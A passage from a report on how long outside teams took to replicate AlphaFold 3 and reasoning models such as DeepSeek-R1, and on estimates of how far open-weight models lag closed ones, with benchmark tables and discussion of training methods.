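Drug companies, other businesses and scientists without an academic affiliation still could not use the model. Understanding AI reported in January 2026 that even eligible scientists received the weights only at DeepMind's "sole discretion." The release was little help to academics who wanted to retrain the model, because it included only the code for making predictions. The terms also barred them from training similar models on AlphaFold 3's output, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. OpenFold had trained on AlphaFold 2's output, using it as self-distillation data.

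DeepMind was still the only source of the AlphaFold 3 weights when Pazienza published a study of the model in 2026. Drug companies have never regained access to AlphaFold 3 itself, so any recovery in their capability has depended on the open replications.

### How close the first replications came

MIT announced that Boltz-1 was as accurate as AlphaFold 3. A later version of the group's paper, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, compares the two directly. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. For proteins bound to other proteins or to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. A variant called Boltz-1x was better at avoiding physically impossible structures, with 97% of its top predictions passing a set of physical checks, compared with about 58% of AlphaFold 3's.

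FoldBench, an independent benchmark, gave a less favourable result. It removes test cases that closely resemble the training data, so a model can't do well just by memorising similar structures. EMBL-EBI reports that AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 64.9% of its protein–small molecule cases, almost 10 percentage points more than Boltz-1, the runner-up. This is a substantial gap in a task that is important for drug discovery. Boltz-1 was useful within six months, but describing it as "AlphaFold 3-level" overstated its accuracy.

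The same group released Boltz-2 in June 2025, again with open code and weights. It can also estimate how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 was not built to do. Its structure predictions remained slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3's, according to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*. Outsiders were therefore ahead of AlphaFold 3 in estimating binding strength but still behind in predicting structures, so their recovery has no single date.

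### OpenFold3 and the errors in its first version

OpenFold had a stricter goal than the MIT group. It aimed to reproduce AlphaFold 3 as closely as possible and release everything needed to train it again, which took longer. Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, dates the first preview to October 2025, 17 months after DeepMind's paper. The preview included weights and code under a licence that permitted commercial use, but it still lacked the training data and did not match AlphaFold 3 in every area.

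Some developers could still build on OpenFold3. Within weeks of the preview, SandboxAQ had used it to make a model that predicts binding strength, which it launched in January 2026 (SandboxAQ, 2026). Adding a new function to a trained model evidently didn't require the full training data.

On 13 March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium announced an improved version of its model and released the training data, weights, training and inference code, and evaluation scripts. Nearly two years after AlphaFold 3, an outside team could finally download a complete set of components for a model close to it in accuracy.

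Producing the data was a large part of the work. DeepMind's paper described a set of predicted structures for about 13 million protein sequences, and OpenFold rebuilt one of the same size, according to its technical report on the new version. The team generated alignments for some 15 million sequences and discarded about 2 million that had too few relatives to be informative. It then predicted two structures for each remaining sequence and kept the one with the higher confidence score. It made these roughly 26 million predictions with AlphaFold 2's weights, which DeepMind had released almost five years earlier.

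The report also lists errors that the developers had found in their own first preview:

- AlphaFold 3 can use known structures of related proteins as templates. The code should have checked whether two positions belonged to the same chain, but it multiplied the chains' identification numbers instead. For chains 1 and 2, a check for equality gives 0 (different chains), while multiplication gives 2.
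- The code lacked a filter to remove templates in which many of the relevant positions had no known coordinates.
- The part of the model that estimates its own accuracy learned from a wrongly calculated score. The set of atom pairs that counted towards the score changed with the quality of the prediction.

None of these mistakes stopped the model from working, which probably made them hard to notice. A crash would have shown the developers where to look, but a loss of a few points of accuracy could have many causes. The first two mistakes concern how templates connect to the rest of the system. Knowing those connections is roughly what Henderson and Clark call architectural knowledge, which they distinguish from knowledge of the parts.

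The new version was also trained on some chemically implausible RNA structures, which came from software for one type of AMD chip. The team noticed the error only after training but corrected the structures before releasing the data, so anyone who retrains the model from the public files will use slightly better data than OpenFold did.

### Disagreement over whether anyone had caught up

ByteDance released Protenix-v1 on 5 February 2026, a few weeks before OpenFold's update. On its Protenix page, ByteDance called it the first fully open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 on a range of benchmarks under equal conditions. The model has 368 million parameters, and ByteDance trained it only on structures published by 30 September 2021, the same cut-off DeepMind used. The cut-off matters because the training data of a model trained on newer structures may include some of the test answers. ByteDance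 trained a separate version on data up to June 2025 for practical use.

OpenFold tested both models and concluded that no replication had fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. OpenFold could not run AlphaFold 3 itself, presumably because companies belong to the consortium, so it relied on an academic collaborator for some of the results.

| Task | OpenFold3's second preview compared with AlphaFold 3 |
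|---|---|
| Single proteins | Level or ahead |
| Protein with RNA | Level or ahead |
| Single DNA or RNA molecules | Slightly behind |
| Protein with protein | Slightly behind |
| Protein with DNA | Slightly behind |
| Protein with small molecule | Behind, but closer than the first preview |
| Antibody with its target | Behind, especially with many attempts |

Most of the differences in the first five rows were within statistical variation. OpenFold found Protenix-v1 about as good as its own model on small molecules and acknowledged that Protenix-v1 was the only replication its model did not generally beat. This part of the report is fairly convincing because a developer has little reason to overstate a rival's performance.

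The two teams' conclusions could both be true because they applied different tests. ByteDance claimed a lead for Protenix-v1 across a selection of benchmarks, with equal computing for each prediction. OpenFold asked whether any model had caught up in every area, including when users let the models make hundreds of attempts.

### Antibodies as the last gap

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise targets such as viruses, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, or antigen, is unusually hard. The two have not usually evolved together, so sequence alignments give few clues about where they touch, and the parts of the antibody that bind are flexible.

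AlphaFold 3 was far from reliable at this itself, with a failure rate above 50% on FoldBench. But the early replications did worse. *IntFold* (2025), which describes another model based on AlphaFold 3's approach, gives success rates for two kinds of complex:

| Model | Protein with protein | Antibody with antigen |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 72.9% | 47.9% |
| IntFold | 72.9% | 37.6% |
| IntFold+ | not given | 43.2% |

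IntFold had caught up with AlphaFold 3 on ordinary protein pairs but was still 10 percentage points behind on antibodies. An average over both would have hidden this difference. A later independent test, *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR*, also found AlphaFold 3 generally ahead of Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and the receptors that immune cells use to recognise threats.

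Part of AlphaFold 3's advantage came from repeated attempts. Users can run the model many times from different random starting points, called seeds, and keep the prediction with the highest confidence score. OpenFold ran its own model and Protenix-v1 with 1,000 seeds each per antibody and compared the results with those from 1,000 AlphaFold 3 seeds. All three models improved with more seeds, but AlphaFold 3 improved faster.

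A model may never produce a good structure, or it may produce one and fail to select it. Researchers separate these failures by comparing the structure the model selects with the best one among all its attempts. Measured by the best structure, OpenFold3 gained more from extra attempts than Protenix-v1, but Protenix-v1 was better at selecting. A team could therefore close some of the gap by improving only the selection step, without retraining the part of the model that builds the structures.

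Open models seem to have passed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies in mid-2026. Biohub released ESMFold2 in May, and Aureka (2026) released OpenDDE in July with a reported success rate of 70.0% on FoldBench's antibody cases. The best structure among OpenDDE's attempts was correct in 81.9% of cases, so it too had trouble identifying its best structure. Tamarind Bio, which runs such models for customers, tested these two and ByteDance's newer Protenix-v2 in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* and found that all three beat AlphaFold 3's published results. The company had expected otherwise, because many earlier claims of this kind had failed under independent testing. It compared the new models with older published figures for AlphaFold 3 rather than running all the models side by side, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a lead this large.

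Excluded developers therefore took about two years to recover capability on this task, compared with six months to produce a useful general model. By then, Isomorphic Labs had a newer system, IsoDDE, which outsiders cannot download. Aureka described OpenDDE as narrowing the gap with IsoDDE.

### Why rebuilding was fast, and which conditions were unusual

Public data was probably the most important condition for these replications. Thousands of biologists had spent decades solving protein structures and depositing them in the Protein Data Bank, so DeepMind and the replicators could train on the same experimental results. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI ever had the filtered text used to train GPT-3. Few other fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank, and even with it, the replicators had to rebuild the sequence alignments and predicted structures used in training.

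The replication teams also had a shared standard for success, because a predicted structure can be compared with one determined by experiment. CASP and CAMEO supply newly solved proteins for these comparisons. The OpenFold team could therefore tell when it had matched AlphaFold 2, while people still argue over whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3.

DeepMind's papers were detailed enough to work from, despite their ambiguities and probable misprints. Leading closed models now rarely come with papers this detailed.

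The replications required moderate computing power at first. OpenFold needed 44 chips for its first model, but 256 newer, faster ones for the second preview of OpenFold3. OpenDDE took about 414,000 GPU-hours, eight times as many as the original OpenFold. These amounts are small compared with those for a leading language model, but too large for most university groups without a sponsor.

The later teams also built heavily on earlier work. Boltz-1 used OpenFold's data, Protenix took over some of its code, and OpenFold3 depended on AlphaFold 2's weights for its predicted structures. The lags after AlphaFold 3 were thus short partly because OpenFold had already spent a year on AlphaFold 2 and DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's weights in 2021. If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold 2 closed as well, the teams replicating AlphaFold 3 would have had to do much of this work first.

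The advantage of public data may not last. Drug companies have many unpublished structures of proteins bound to possible drugs, while the Protein Data Bank has relatively few. Citing *Nature*, IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد* reports that a group of these companies retrained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 private structures and got much better results than models trained on public data alone. They could do this only because OpenFold had released a retrainable model, but outsiders can't repeat it without the private structures. Public projects have begun to produce similar data, though on a smaller scale so far. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that one of them, OpenBind, released 717 new structures with its first open model in August 2026.

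## Open replications of reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, but kept the training method and the model's full reasoning secret. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model called R1. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the method, but not the training data or the training code. A team led by ByteDance researchers scored far below DeepSeek when it first followed the paper. The team caught up within eight weeks of R1's release, though only on a model much smaller than R1. Other developers trained their models directly on R1's answers, which was faster and cheaper.

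### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved about a tenth. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and reported that accuracy rose with both more training and more thinking time. It did not disclose the algorithm, the settings or the data.

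Customers could use an early version immediately, but they saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full reasoning, including competitive advantage. A strong model's worked solutions are good training data for a weaker one, so hiding them removed one way for other developers to catch up.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports an AIME score of 79.8%, slightly above o1's 74.4%. DeepSeek's recovery lag on this test was therefore just over four months, with only OpenAI's outline to work from. But DeepSeek had already published its own reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024, and it had a strong base model, the 671-billion-parameter V3. According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those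 behind o1.

Some of R1's ability may still have come indirectly from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not include these on purpose. DeepSeek denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

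R1's weights let anyone with enough chips use the model, which in practice meant at least two machines with eight Nvidia H100s each. The weights alone were not enough to build such a model. When Hugging Face began an open reproduction about a week after the release, it listed the missing pieces as the training pipeline and the synthetic data, which DeepSeek's own models had written.

### How a model learns from checkable answers

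Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training because a computer can check the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as one reason the approach became central to o1, R1 and similar systems. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, works roughly like this:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
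3. The training program works out how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The process repeats with new questions, thousands of times.

The third step uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

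If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so when successes are rare, each one changes the model more than each failure does.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from its V3 model without grading the reasoning itself or first showing it worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, while its answers grew much longer and it began to check its own work. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages for R1, including training on about 800,000 selected examples.

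*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, calls this the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed a similar recipe. The number of examples in R1's first stage is still unclear, since the textbook puts it at more than 100,000 and DeepSeek's paper puts it in the thousands.

The method also suits a limited range of tasks. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to check, and they found no reliable automatic reward for writing.

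### DAPO and the missing 17 points

The best test of whether DeepSeek's published method was enough to replicate its results is *DAPO*, a paper dated 17 March 2025 by Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. Besides training R1, DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported an AIME 2024 score of 47%. The DAPO team could start from the same model, so a weaker base could not explain any shortfall.

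The team's first run with GRPO scored 30% on a 30-problem test, or about 9 correct answers against DeepSeek's 14. The team then made five cumulative changes and reached 50%.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO as first tried | 30% | – |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36% | 6 |
| Raise the upper limit on probability changes | 38% | 2 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41% | 3 |
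| Give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| Drop questions that all attempts got right or wrong | 50% | 8 |

Two of the changes deal with answer length. Training software cuts off answers at a set limit and usually penalizes any answer that reaches it. This also penalizes sound reasoning that ran out of room, which gives the model a misleading signal. Yu and colleagues first excluded cut-off answers from training. They then added a penalty that rises from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

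The limit on probability changes keeps training stable, but it also limits how much the model explores. At the usual setting of 0.2, an update gets no benefit from raising a token's probability by more than a fifth, so a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, while the limit doesn't restrict one at 90%. Unusual approaches therefore rarely became common, and the model's attempts at a question grew nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

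GRPO also gave every answer the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counted a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long reasoning and was barely penalized for long stretches of gibberish. Giving every token equal weight raised the score by only one point, but the team found that it made training steadier.

The largest gain came from drawing questions until the batch contained only those the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. As a model improves, it gets more questions entirely right, so without this filtering a growing part of each batch is wasted.

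The individual gains are less certain than the total. Each change was tested on top of the earlier ones, so adding them in a different order could have divided the 20 points differently. The paper also gives a single score for each version, and one point is less than a third of a problem, so luck in training might account for the smallest gains.

The team also had to rebuild the data, so it collected 17,000 competition questions and rewrote many to have whole-number answers, which a program can check without error. For a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version asked for the sum of 11, 2 and 6, which is 19. DeepSeek's questions were not available for comparison, so differences between the two sets may explain part of the original gap.

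Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical details. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, reached a similar conclusion in May. DeepSeek supplied some of the details that September, when Guo and colleagues published a longer version of the paper in *Nature*. They give the limit on probability changes in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning as 10, fifty times the usual 0.2, so a token's probability could rise from 1% to 11% in one round. They call the setting crucial because a low value hurts performance and a high one can make training unstable.

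The DAPO team had moved in the right direction six months earlier, though not nearly as far. It isn't known whether DeepSeek used the same value in its Qwen experiment, but publishing that number would probably have saved several teams some work.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero's simpler route

That March, in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the same Qwen model and reached a similar result by a different method. The group, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, wrote its own training software on top of an existing open framework and assembled about 129,000 questions from public collections and generated puzzles. It left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, and used a model to discard questions that were too easy or that the model never solved.

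| Test | DeepSeek's Qwen-32B experiment | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0% | 55.5% |

These results match DeepSeek's. The paper's claim of superior performance is too strong, because the AIME lead amounts to a third of one problem.

Open-Reasoner-Zero probably used more answers in training than DeepSeek's run with Qwen, although it claims to need only a tenth of the training steps. It used 8,192 answers per step, or roughly 9.8 million over about 1,200 steps. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek did the same with Qwen, ten times as many steps would come to about 6 million answers.

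The group replaced GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. A setting called λ controls how directly the final reward reaches earlier tokens. At the common value of 0.95, the reward shrinks by 5% with each token, so a token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of it directly. Training on reasoning thousands of tokens long then depends almost entirely on the second model's predictions. Hu and colleagues found training unstable at 0.95 and steady at 1. The longer version of DeepSeek's paper similarly reports that PPO did far worse than GRPO at 0.95 and almost as well at 1.

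Open-Reasoner-Zero kept the 0.2 limit that had caused the DAPO team trouble, probably because it updated the main model only once per batch of answers, so the limit had no effect. DAPO made 16 updates per batch. A developer who took the limit from one project and the update schedule from the other could easily end up with a worse model than either.

### Hugging Face's Open-R1

Hugging Face planned its reproduction in three steps. It would first copy DeepSeek's small distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's solutions. Next it would rebuild the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally it would take a base model through all the stages of R1. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's code page, records its progress:

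| Date in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 February | First parts of the training and testing software |
| 10 February | 220,000 mathematics solutions generated with R1 |
| 11 March | 100,000 solutions to programming problems |
| 26 May | 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, coding and science, and a finished 7-billion-parameter model |

Copying the small models therefore took about four months from R1's release, though models trained on the February data already matched DeepSeek's in mathematics. The page does not list the second or third step as complete.

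The finished model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's model of the same size. It was also slightly ahead in science and coding, but behind on MATH-500, with 89.0% against 93.5%. The AIME lead means little because it is smaller than the gap between two other results for DeepSeek's model, which scored 50.8% in a separate test by Hugging Face and 55.5% in DeepSeek's own report.

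Generating the solutions took practical work even with access to R1's weights. R1's answers averaged 6,000 tokens, and some ran past 20,000. On the minimum of 16 chips, memory filled up so quickly that the system could handle only eight requests at once. Hugging Face doubled the number of chips, which allowed 32. Sending requests in batches also left chips idle while the longest answers finished, so the team switched to sending a new request whenever an old one ended. These small discoveries, similar to many in Meta's OPT logbook, took the team a week.

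These three projects matched DeepSeek's side experiments on models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, but none retrained R1 itself. The smaller models scored far below the main model, with reinforcement learning bringing Qwen-32B to 47% on AIME and the much larger V3 to 77.9%.

### Training on worked examples

Distillation was an easier option for a developer who only wanted a good 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000 of the examples produced for R1, scored 72.6%, 25 points more than the same base model reached through reinforcement learning. Distillation also required neither a reward system nor thousands of rounds of trial and error.

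Far fewer examples could also work. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and recorded the full reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as it solved them. Gemini's API showed this reasoning at the time, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. The group removed faulty entries and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, covering 50 subjects and favouring those with long solutions.

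Training the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The group then had the software add the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, so that it kept reasoning and often found a mistake. This raised the score to 56.7%, close to Gemini's 60.0%.

How the examples were selected mattered a great deal. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the collection gave 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% and took 394 GPU-hours. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 selected solutions reached the right answer, so their correctness mattered surprisingly little. The model seems to have learned how to work through problems more than any particular mathematics.

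Similar projects used the same size of model:

| Model | Training examples | Source of the examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-preview (Alibaba) | 43.3% |
| s1, without the added "Wait" | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6% |

Bespoke-32B used Sky-T1's data process but took its solutions from R1, so the better teacher probably accounts for most of the 20-point difference between the two models. R1's release also helped the s1 group, which soon made an improved version of its model using R1's solutions instead of Gemini's.

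### Why the base model mattered

A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens in Qwen's original training data already included a great deal of reasoning, and that their examples merely activated what Qwen had learned from it. They did not test this by repeating the experiment on a weak model.

Open-Reasoner-Zero offers some indirect support, because the group applied its reinforcement learning recipe to Qwen models of four sizes. The AIME 2024 scores were 1.0% with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.5% with 1.5 billion, 17.9% with 7 billion and 48.1% with 32 billion. A good recipe evidently achieved little without a capable base model. Yu and colleagues report that their model hardly ever reconsidered its earlier steps at first and began to do so only during training. That seems to point the other way, but it doesn't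 settle the matter, because a model may be able to do something it rarely does in its answers.

Part of the gains may also have come from test problems in Qwen's training data, since the 2024 AIME took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. The s1 group removed test questions from its own examples but couldn't remove them from the data Qwen was trained on. Open-Reasoner-Zero's score fell from 48.1% on the 2024 contest to 36.0% on the 2025 contest, which was held after Qwen2.5 came out, though the newer problems may have been harder. The comparison between DAPO and DeepSeek is still fair because both started with the same model.

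### Does imitation copy ability or only style?

Two years earlier, researchers had good reason to doubt that distillation could transfer much ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models about as good as ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge and coding they had barely improved on their base models, except on tasks that closely resembled the training examples. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model improved the results a lot, but adding more imitation data made little difference.

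The later results contradict this finding less than they appear to. The s1 group started from a much stronger base model, as the 2023 paper had recommended. It also focused on the kind of problem it wanted to solve, and imitation had worked in 2023 when it was targeted in this way.

The material had changed since 2023, when ChatGPT's answers were mostly finished text that showed little of the work behind them. R1 and Gemini showed every step, including false starts and corrections, so a model could copy the procedure. Unlike copying a polished tone, copying a style of checking one's work raises the number of correct answers.

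The old limit still applies to knowledge, because a developer can acquire a method of reasoning from a small set of examples but not the facts to reason about. With the added "Wait", s1 beat o1-preview, the early version of o1, by 12 points on AIME 2024. On the PhD-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 59.6%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

Distillation also gives only part of build capability. A team that trains on R1's solutions can make a good small model, but it depends on someone else to produce the next, better teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a teacher, which is why Hugging Face still planned its second and third steps.

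### What laboratories still withhold

By late 2025, outsiders had a public substitute for most of what DeepSeek had kept back.

| Component | o1 | R1 | What outsiders could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Released | R1 |
| Full reasoning | Withheld | Visible | Hugging Face's 350,000 R1 solutions |
| Method | Brief outline | Published, with more detail in September 2025 | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero |
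| Training questions | Withheld | Described but not released | Question sets from the same two projects |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Open-R1 |

The *Nature* version of the R1 paper describes the training questions in some detail, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed it, thought DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. A published critique, promoted in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, objected that the training data remained opaque and the work hard to reproduce. The paper does reveal the algorithm, but the critic is right that the data remains opaque. For a developer who wants a model as good as R1, the algorithm is more useful than the data, since other teams have shown that public questions are sufficient.

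Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 family also includes reasoning models. Replication at larger scale has taken longer. *Ring-Zero*, published in July 2026, 18 months after R1, extends R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters. It cites DAPO and describes problems that the R1 paper had not prepared anyone for. For example, the fast software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The model then learns from answers drawn from probabilities that don't quite match its own, and training can fail for no visible reason.

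Agents are harder to reproduce than models that solve mathematics problems. An agent may work for an hour inside a software project, so training it requires a working copy of the project, the tools and a set of tests, all run many times. Guo and colleagues made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each evaluation took so long. Even for short programming contests, Hugging Face had to run the model's code in isolated environments rented from other companies, whose services limited the number of requests. It also had to generate test cases, since the contest sites don't publish all of theirs.

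Laboratories rarely release these training environments or the programs that grade the agents' work. Hu and colleagues could collect their mathematics questions from public sites, but there is no comparable stock of realistic office and engineering tasks with reliable automatic grading. Outsiders trying to replicate agents may therefore be held up mainly by the training data, which was fairly easy to replace for R1.

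## How long open-weight models take to match closed ones

Researchers time replications of particular closed systems. They also measure how long open-weight models take, by any method, to reach a test score that a closed model reached first. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and ten months. The range is wide mainly because researchers use different tests and disagree about what counts as a match.

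### How to compute the lag

The simplest method comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* For each new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, then subtract the dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with the same or a higher score

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 103 days (3.4 months) later.

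This calculation measures only past delays. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60, and nobody could know in June how long open-weight models would take to match that score.

The lag also grows between releases. If the best open-weight model is 103 days behind at its launch and no better one appears for 40 days, the lag reaches 143 days. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over launch days alone.

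### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its page *Open-weight models* also lists estimates for particular skills. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used METR's data on the length of task that a model completes half the time, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The most recent figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

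| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability (ECI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability (ECI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
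| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Ten months of models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability (a cyber version of ECI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Epoch's first estimate was 3.5 months, given as "3 months" in the headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months is well within that interval. Epoch also changed its method between the two estimates, from averaging over score levels to averaging over days, so the two figures alone are poor evidence that the gap widened.

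The lag has varied widely around the averages. By Epoch's count, open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically tied with the best closed model at the time.

Most of these estimates also follow only the best open-weight model available. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A typical maker of open-weight models is probably further behind than the headline figures suggest.

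### What counts as a match

Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, so two models with slightly different scores may be equally good. To allow for this, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

This rule is generous because a model that lost 94 times out of 100 would still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

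The speed of the frontier offers a rough check. Epoch put the average gap in early 2026 at 8 ECI points, and in separate work on the ECI frontier trend it found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take:

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

That is nearer to six months than to four. The four-month figure is best understood as the shortest lag that the data plausibly allow.

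Closed models also improve in steps, and an open-weight model's score often falls between those of two closed models. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI of 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is 8.4 months counted from GPT-5 and 5.0 months counted from Gemini 3 Pro. The formula at the start of this section uses the first closed model that scored at or above the open one, so it tends to give the shorter lag.

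### Public and private tests

Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, so developers can train on similar ones, or on the questions themselves if they fail to filter them out of their data. Private benchmarks make this harder.

One 2026 analysis compared open-weight and closed models across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It divided most benchmarks into steps of 5 percentage points and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each step and an open-weight model doing the same, which gave about 110 gaps. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Both gaps had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

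The obvious explanation for the longer lag on private benchmarks is that makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public ones. Epoch gives the same reason for thinking its own estimate may be too low. But all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so some of the extra lag may reflect a real weakness in reasoning.

Other problems could make the private figure too high. Testers who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which could have let closed models reach some scores sooner. Deciding which gaps to accept also required judgement, because few benchmarks had results for every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and the analysts overruled some.

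Even so, the private figure is probably the better guide for a developer with unfamiliar work, because customers' problems are more like questions a model has not seen before than like a published test.

### Narrow skills and long tasks

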